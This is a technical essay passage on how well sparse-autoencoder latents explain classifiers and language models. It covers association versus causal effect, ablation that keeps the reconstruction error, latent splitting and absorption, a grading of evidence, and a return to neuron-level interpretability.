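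Deleting a suspicious latent is easier than rebuilding the dataset, but it may achieve less. After retraining, the classifier can shift the weight to a near-duplicate of the deleted latent. Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing latents whose labels looked irrelevant from three probes that did badly on unfamiliar texts. This raised the AUC of two probes by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than they had lost on those texts.

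Even a pattern that really is typical of AI writing can be unfair evidence against an individual. The human reviews in Dugan and colleagues' dataset come from conferences between 2016 and 2024, and only 11 of them activate the latent for bold headings with colons. If a reviewer today formats their notes in Markdown, the notes would also activate it, and the display would correctly show that this counted towards AI.

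## Does the display match what the underlying network computes?

A display can describe the classifier exactly and still misrepresent the network whose activity the classifier reads. Often this doesn't matter. In the standard version of Dugan and colleagues' detector, Gemma 2 only supplies the activity, so a student contesting the result doesn't need to know what else Gemma 2 does with those latents.

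Whether the display matches the network's computation matters when the network itself makes the decision, as with the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues study in SAEfarer, or when the display's wording shifts from describing the classifier to describing the network. For example, "A latent for stock phrases added 0.8 to the score" describes the weighted sum, while "The language model noticed a stock phrase and concluded that an AI wrote this" is a claim about the network and needs a different kind of evidence.

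### Predicting an output without affecting it

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a value predicts a network's output but has no effect on it. The network holds two copies of the same number and computes its output from the second copy alone. A latent that reads the first copy predicts the output perfectly because the copies always agree. A linear probe on the first copy implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0.

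Something similar could happen in the news classifier. Football reports tend to contain both team names and scores such as 3–1. If the network uses the team names to classify texts as "Sports", a latent for scores will still be active in most of the texts it labels "Sports", and SAEfarer will rank that latent near the top for the class.

Collecting more articles wouldn't necessarily help. Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit pushes the activity in a direction it never takes on ordinary texts, data from those texts are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The proof assumes no special knowledge of what the later layers compute. To learn the effect, someone has to make the edit, or at least calculate how sensitive the later layers are to it.

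### Removing a latent without damaging the rest

The obvious way to remove a latent is to run the SAE, set the latent to zero, decode the result and put it into the network in place of the original activity. But the SAE never rebuilds the activity perfectly, so this also deletes whatever it failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a cleaner edit. Let $h$ be the network's activity on one token (not a pooled latent, as in the classifier's formula), $z$ its latents, and $D$ and $b$ the decoder's weights and offsets. The reconstruction error is $e = h - (b + Dz)$. If $z'$ is the edited list of latents, adding the error back gives

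$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

so the activity changes only by what the edited latents had put there.

Suppose the network's activity is (3, 1), the SAE reconstructs it as (2.6, 1.2), and the network's output is the first number plus half the second. The latent to remove contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction.

| Activity passed on | Value | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 3.5 | – |
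| Reconstruction, nothing removed | (2.6, 1.2) | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Latent removed, error kept | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Latent removed, error lost | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The latent's true effect is 2.0, and the SAE causes the other 0.3 of the drop. This exaggerates the effect modestly here, but a latent that contributes only (0.1, 0) would show a drop of 0.4 instead of 0.1, making a trivial latent look moderately important.

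The same 0.3 is also part of the network's output that no latent accounts for. A display that explains a network's decision should therefore give the reconstruction error its own bar, separate from the remainder.

Even when the error is kept, an edit may create a combination of activity that no text would produce, and the later layers may respond to it oddly. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest controls including an edit of the same size in a random direction, a replacement value that the latent takes naturally on other texts, and a check on outputs that the edit shouldn't affect.

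### How often association gets the effect wrong

Guo and colleagues measured how much association can mislead in four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B), each with a published SAE. The models completed short prompts from eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers, and the researchers used the log-probability of the right answer as the output.

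They predicted how ablating each latent would change the output, using either a probe's coefficient or the gradient. A probe's coefficient shows how the output rises and falls with the latent across prompts. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the latent's activity changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, computes it for every latent at once. They then ablated the latents, keeping the reconstruction error. Where an ablation changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe's coefficient did so in 17–35%.

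The probe's score looks very poor against the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counts as a miss. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, and in about a third of cases in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no effect where the gradient showed one. Almost all of the latents in those cases were inactive on the last token but active earlier in the prompt.

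In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first for the task on a measure of association barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates that a latent's rank may not match the effect of ablating it, but doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

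The gap between the probe's prediction and the gradient's can come from three places:

- **The response curves.** Suppose the output is 0 while a latent's activation is below 5 and 1 above that, and every activation in the data is either 0 or 10. A straight line through the data rises by 0.1 per unit, yet at both 0 and 10 a small change in the latent does nothing.
- **The latent travels with something else.** A probe gives it credit for everything that rises and falls alongside it, such as the second copy of a number or activity on other tokens. An edit changes the latent alone.
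- **The size of the edit goes with the network's sensitivity.** Suppose a latent is active in one prompt out of ten, with an activation of 10, and only in that prompt does the output respond to it, by 1 per unit. Removing it lowers the output by 10 there, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average sensitivity (0.1) gives only 0.1.

Gradients can fail too. With the step-shaped response, removing the latent takes the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts no change. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small changes almost exactly. When they changed a latent by as much as its highest observed activation, the predicted direction was still right nearly every time. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half.

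Pooling latents over the whole text helps a little because the classifier then uses every token, which mostly keeps it from missing earlier ones. But when the researchers averaged over positions this way, their probes still overstated the latents' effects overall.

They still consider association a quick way to find candidates. SAEfarer could keep its ranking and show each latent's gradient or ablation result beside it. A latent with a strong association but no effect would then be easy to spot.

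### When removing a latent changes almost nothing

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method as a sparse-feature classifier. They took each latent's maximum value over a stretch of text and trained L1-penalised logistic regressions on these values to predict when two small Gemma 3 models would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Prediction worked moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.715 at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then removed latents that mostly tracked formatting, topic or the answer's letter, and edited the rest one at a time.

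Of 41,280 edits to the question or the answer options, 102 changed the model's answer. Thirty-five of these corrected a wrong answer, 36 made a right answer wrong, and 31 replaced one wrong answer with another. The edits shifted the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than edits to random active latents did (0.187 against 0.146), but the direction of the shift wasn't stable when the researchers changed the prompt's format or reordered the options. These results give very little support for showing users a list of these latents headed "why the model got this wrong".

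An image classifier gives a similar result. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a network that sorts images into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight latents that were fairly easy to interpret, including ones for landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was most active. Each image is divided into a 7 × 7 grid of patches.

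| Change to the picture or the network | Average drop in the right class's score | Predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent suppressed across the whole picture | 0.098 | 0% |
| The patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| 3 × 3 block around the patch blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 × 3 block blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a single latent never changed the predicted class, but blurring the block around the latent's strongest patch changed it in more than a fifth of cases, about five times as often as blurring a block elsewhere. The latents therefore identified parts of the picture that affected the prediction.

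Sharma thinks the likely reason is that the network recognises an aircraft from many redundant cues, and each latent carries a small part of the evidence. The results also fit a more troubling explanation, that the landing-gear latent is close to irrelevant and merely occurs in the same place as whatever the network does use.

The published numbers make it hard to choose between these explanations. Suppressing the chosen latents had more effect than suppressing random ones, but this is only weak evidence that the chosen latents matter. Suppressing random latents lowered the score by 0.000 on average, probably because a random latent is inactive in most pictures and suppressing an inactive latent does nothing. A better test, which Sharma proposes as future work, is to suppress related latents together. If suppressing every landing-gear latent changes the predicted class, the prediction depends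 on them as a group. If it doesn't, the network is probably relying on something else in that part of the picture.

The comparison with blurring is also uneven, because a 3 × 3 block can cover 9 of the 49 patches, and blurring it disturbs every latent active there. Sharma chose the displayed latents for being readable and varied, so they may not have been the largest contributors, and a display of the top contributors could do better.

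In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) chose dominant latents in a network that recognises ten very different kinds of object. Suppressing the main latent for churches cut the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. The edit was less targeted than an ablation because it weakened all the final weights that the latent's direction passes through. However, adding an offset along the latent's direction without changing the weights worked about as well.

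In the same network, a latent for towers was active on both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but largely not on churches, presumably because steeples and stained glass also identify churches. So if suppressing a latent doesn't change accuracy on one class, the network may still use it for that class or need it for another.

### Edits that work through an unused route

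Even an edit that changes the output exactly as predicted can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues. Text A gives the activity (2, 0, 1) and text B gives (0, 0, 0). The later layers add the second and third numbers to produce the output, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first number differs between the texts but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero in both texts, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

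Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the difference between the texts, and copies A's value along that direction into B:

$$h'_B = h_B + \frac{(1,1,0)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{2}\,(1,1,0) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output for B rises from 0 to 1, the same as for A, which seems to confirm the idea, but the third number is still 0. The edit took its signal from a number that the network does not use and changed the output through one that is normally inactive.

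Copying A's numbers into B one at a time reveals the mistake. Copying only the first or only the second leaves the output at 0, while copying only the third raises it to 1. This check is much harder in a real network, which has thousands of numbers per token and no such tidy division.

The example doesn't show that latents in trained SAEs generally behave like this, and Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that they do. Changing this latent in this way does change the verdict, which is enough for someone who only wants to steer the network. But it doesn't support the claim that the network reached its verdict through this latent, and a display for non-specialists could easily imply that it did.

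### Whether latents are the network's own units

All these tests take the list of latents as given, but a different SAE would have produced a different list. One cause is splitting. For example, a small SAE might have a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE has separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded text.

A latent can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active latents favours the nine combined latents, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann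 and colleagues (2025) found real cases by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They also moved latents between SAEs of different sizes, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2. Some latents in the larger SAEs were finer versions of ones in the smaller SAEs. Others carried information that the smaller SAEs had missed altogether, and a display can't list a reason if its SAE has no latent for it.

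Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful if the builder picks a size that suits the task. This seems a good approach for a display, because a misconduct panel needs reasons at a level it can discuss. One latent for "thanks the authors" may serve the panel better than five narrower ones, regardless of which is closer to how the network works.

Absorption is more awkward because it makes an inactive latent misleading. It happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In a peer-review detector, a latent for praise might be active on "careful" and "convincing" but not on "thorough", because the latent for "thorough" already represents the praise. A reader would see no praise in the list and conclude that the network had represented none. Ablating the "thorough" latent would remove the praise along with the word.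 Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine latents together, partly to reduce absorption.

Absorption can't be the full explanation, though. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether a noun's latents stay active when an adjective is added before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active. In 200 sequences of increasingly detailed phrases, typically 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone became inactive. Matryoshka SAEs showed broadly the same pattern as other SAEs.

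The information may not be gone, because in the middle layers about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The network may already have used them before the layer where the SAE is applied. But someone who changes "a review" to "a thorough review" may switch off latents on the word "review", even though they didn't edit that word. This may be one reason the rewrites in Dugan and colleagues' tests disturbed latents they weren't aimed at. In SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents per token, such as the eight in SAEfarer, every new latent displaces another.

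*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that retraining an SAE can also change its latents. Two SAEs can then list different contributions that add up to the same correct output. Suppose the activity is (2, 2) and the output is the sum of the two numbers. An SAE with latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives two contributions of 2, while one with a single latent for (1, 1) gives one contribution of 4. If the network computed the two numbers separately, the first list is closer to what it did, but reconstruction can't show this because both SAEs reconstruct the activity exactly.

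The reply is that the unstable latents as a group cover much the same directions in each training run, so statements about groups are safer than statements about single latents. A builder could train several SAEs and show only the reasons that recur across them. This would guard against results that appear by chance in one run, although Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent's recurrence doesn't show that its label is right.

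Researchers can compare an SAE's interpretability scores with random baselines. They either randomise parts of the SAE or train an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. In a 2026 comparison by Heap and colleagues, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs for random and trained networks got similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score in those settings was not evidence of a learned computation. The scores were probably similar because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, and an SAE can find a feature such as "the word thorough" in those patterns.

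Similar averages can still hide differences between individual latents. The result is fairly harmless for a classifier built on latents, because a latent that reliably detects "thorough" is a usable input wherever the pattern came from. But a builder can't cite a high label score as evidence that the network itself uses the word.

### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues sort evidence about latents by what someone wants to claim. Their table, slightly simplified, is useful for checking the wording of a display:

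| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the latent | Selected examples that activate it | The label predicts activity on new examples, both active and silent | The label also holds up against near misses and doesn't fit similar latents |
| The latent predicts something | A correlation in the training data | It predicts new data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works on other kinds of data, against rivals with the same information, with checks for confounding and leaks |
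| The latent plays a part in the network's computation | It is active when the behaviour occurs, or a poorly controlled edit changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes in meaning have matching effects, and tests allow for reconstruction error and other routes |
| Editing the latent controls the network | A few successful examples | It beats a baseline, and someone has measured the side effects | It beats equally well-tuned rivals, reliably and lastingly |

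Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, not to a whole paper, so the same display can have strong evidence in one row and weak evidence in another. The first two rows matter most for a classifier built on latents. Dugan and colleagues' detector has at least moderate evidence in both, since they tested its labels on separate snippets and its verdicts on unfamiliar texts. The detector needs evidence in the third row only if the display includes claims about Gemma 2.

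In SAEfarer, by contrast, the network makes the decisions, so explaining them requires evidence in the third row, where a ranking by association is weak. Edits to single latents wouldn't necessarily reach the last column either. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of grammatical agreement by Marks and colleagues as an example of better evidence. Marks and colleagues traced connections between latents, kept the reconstruction error as a separate part of their account, and tested that account with controlled edits. Even this evidence supports a role for the latents only in the cases tested.

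### Reading neurons instead of latents

Many of these problems exist because an SAE is a second model, trained to imitate the activity of the first. They would disappear if people could read the network's own neurons. In October 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people mostly can. These neurons are the hidden units of a network's feed-forward blocks, or of the layers in an image network, not the 768 raw activations per token that SAEfarer starts from.

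The standard example of an unreadable neuron, from an early image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he traces that neuron's response to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged.

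He calls this a working hypothesis, but *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in a language model as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. The same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" both for a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper)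 and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). The two questions look like a random mixture when only the neuron's activations are considered.

If this holds up, a display built on neurons would avoid reconstruction error, the need to choose a dictionary size, and lists that change when the dictionary is retrained. Because the network computes with the neurons themselves, an auditor could switch one off and know that the edit removed only that neuron.

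It would not show whether a given neuron affects a given decision. Like a latent, a neuron can accompany a decision without affecting it, so the builder would still need gradients or ablations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Someone who ablates one neuron at a time would therefore have the same trouble telling redundant neurons from irrelevant ones.

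The John neuron can also be labelled by its input or its output. Its automatic description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John, but a label based on its output would lead a reader to look for "John" in a question about password software. The finding that neurons are tidy comes largely from their outputs, while a text detector depends on when a neuron is active, so the finding may be less useful for building one than it first appears.

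The length of an explanation could be the biggest obstacle for non-specialists. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. No one can read a list that long, so a display would still have to select a few neurons and show the rest as a remainder, which might be very large.

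The important neurons also change from one input to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identifies the most influential 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of those lists made up a median of only about 4% of an example's list. These recurring neurons were specific to their task, since removing them hurt performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons did. Still, an auditor using one short list for a whole dataset would miss most of what drove each decision. The paper reports preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features don't solve this problem either, so it isn't a reason to go back to those features.

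A builder could avoid some of this by using neurons instead of latents as inputs to the sparse classifier, which would still give a short list with exact contributions. In the post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Training a classifier on neurons might close that gap. Comparing it with a classifier trained on latents, using the same texts and readers, would show whether the SAE's benefit still justifies its reconstruction error.
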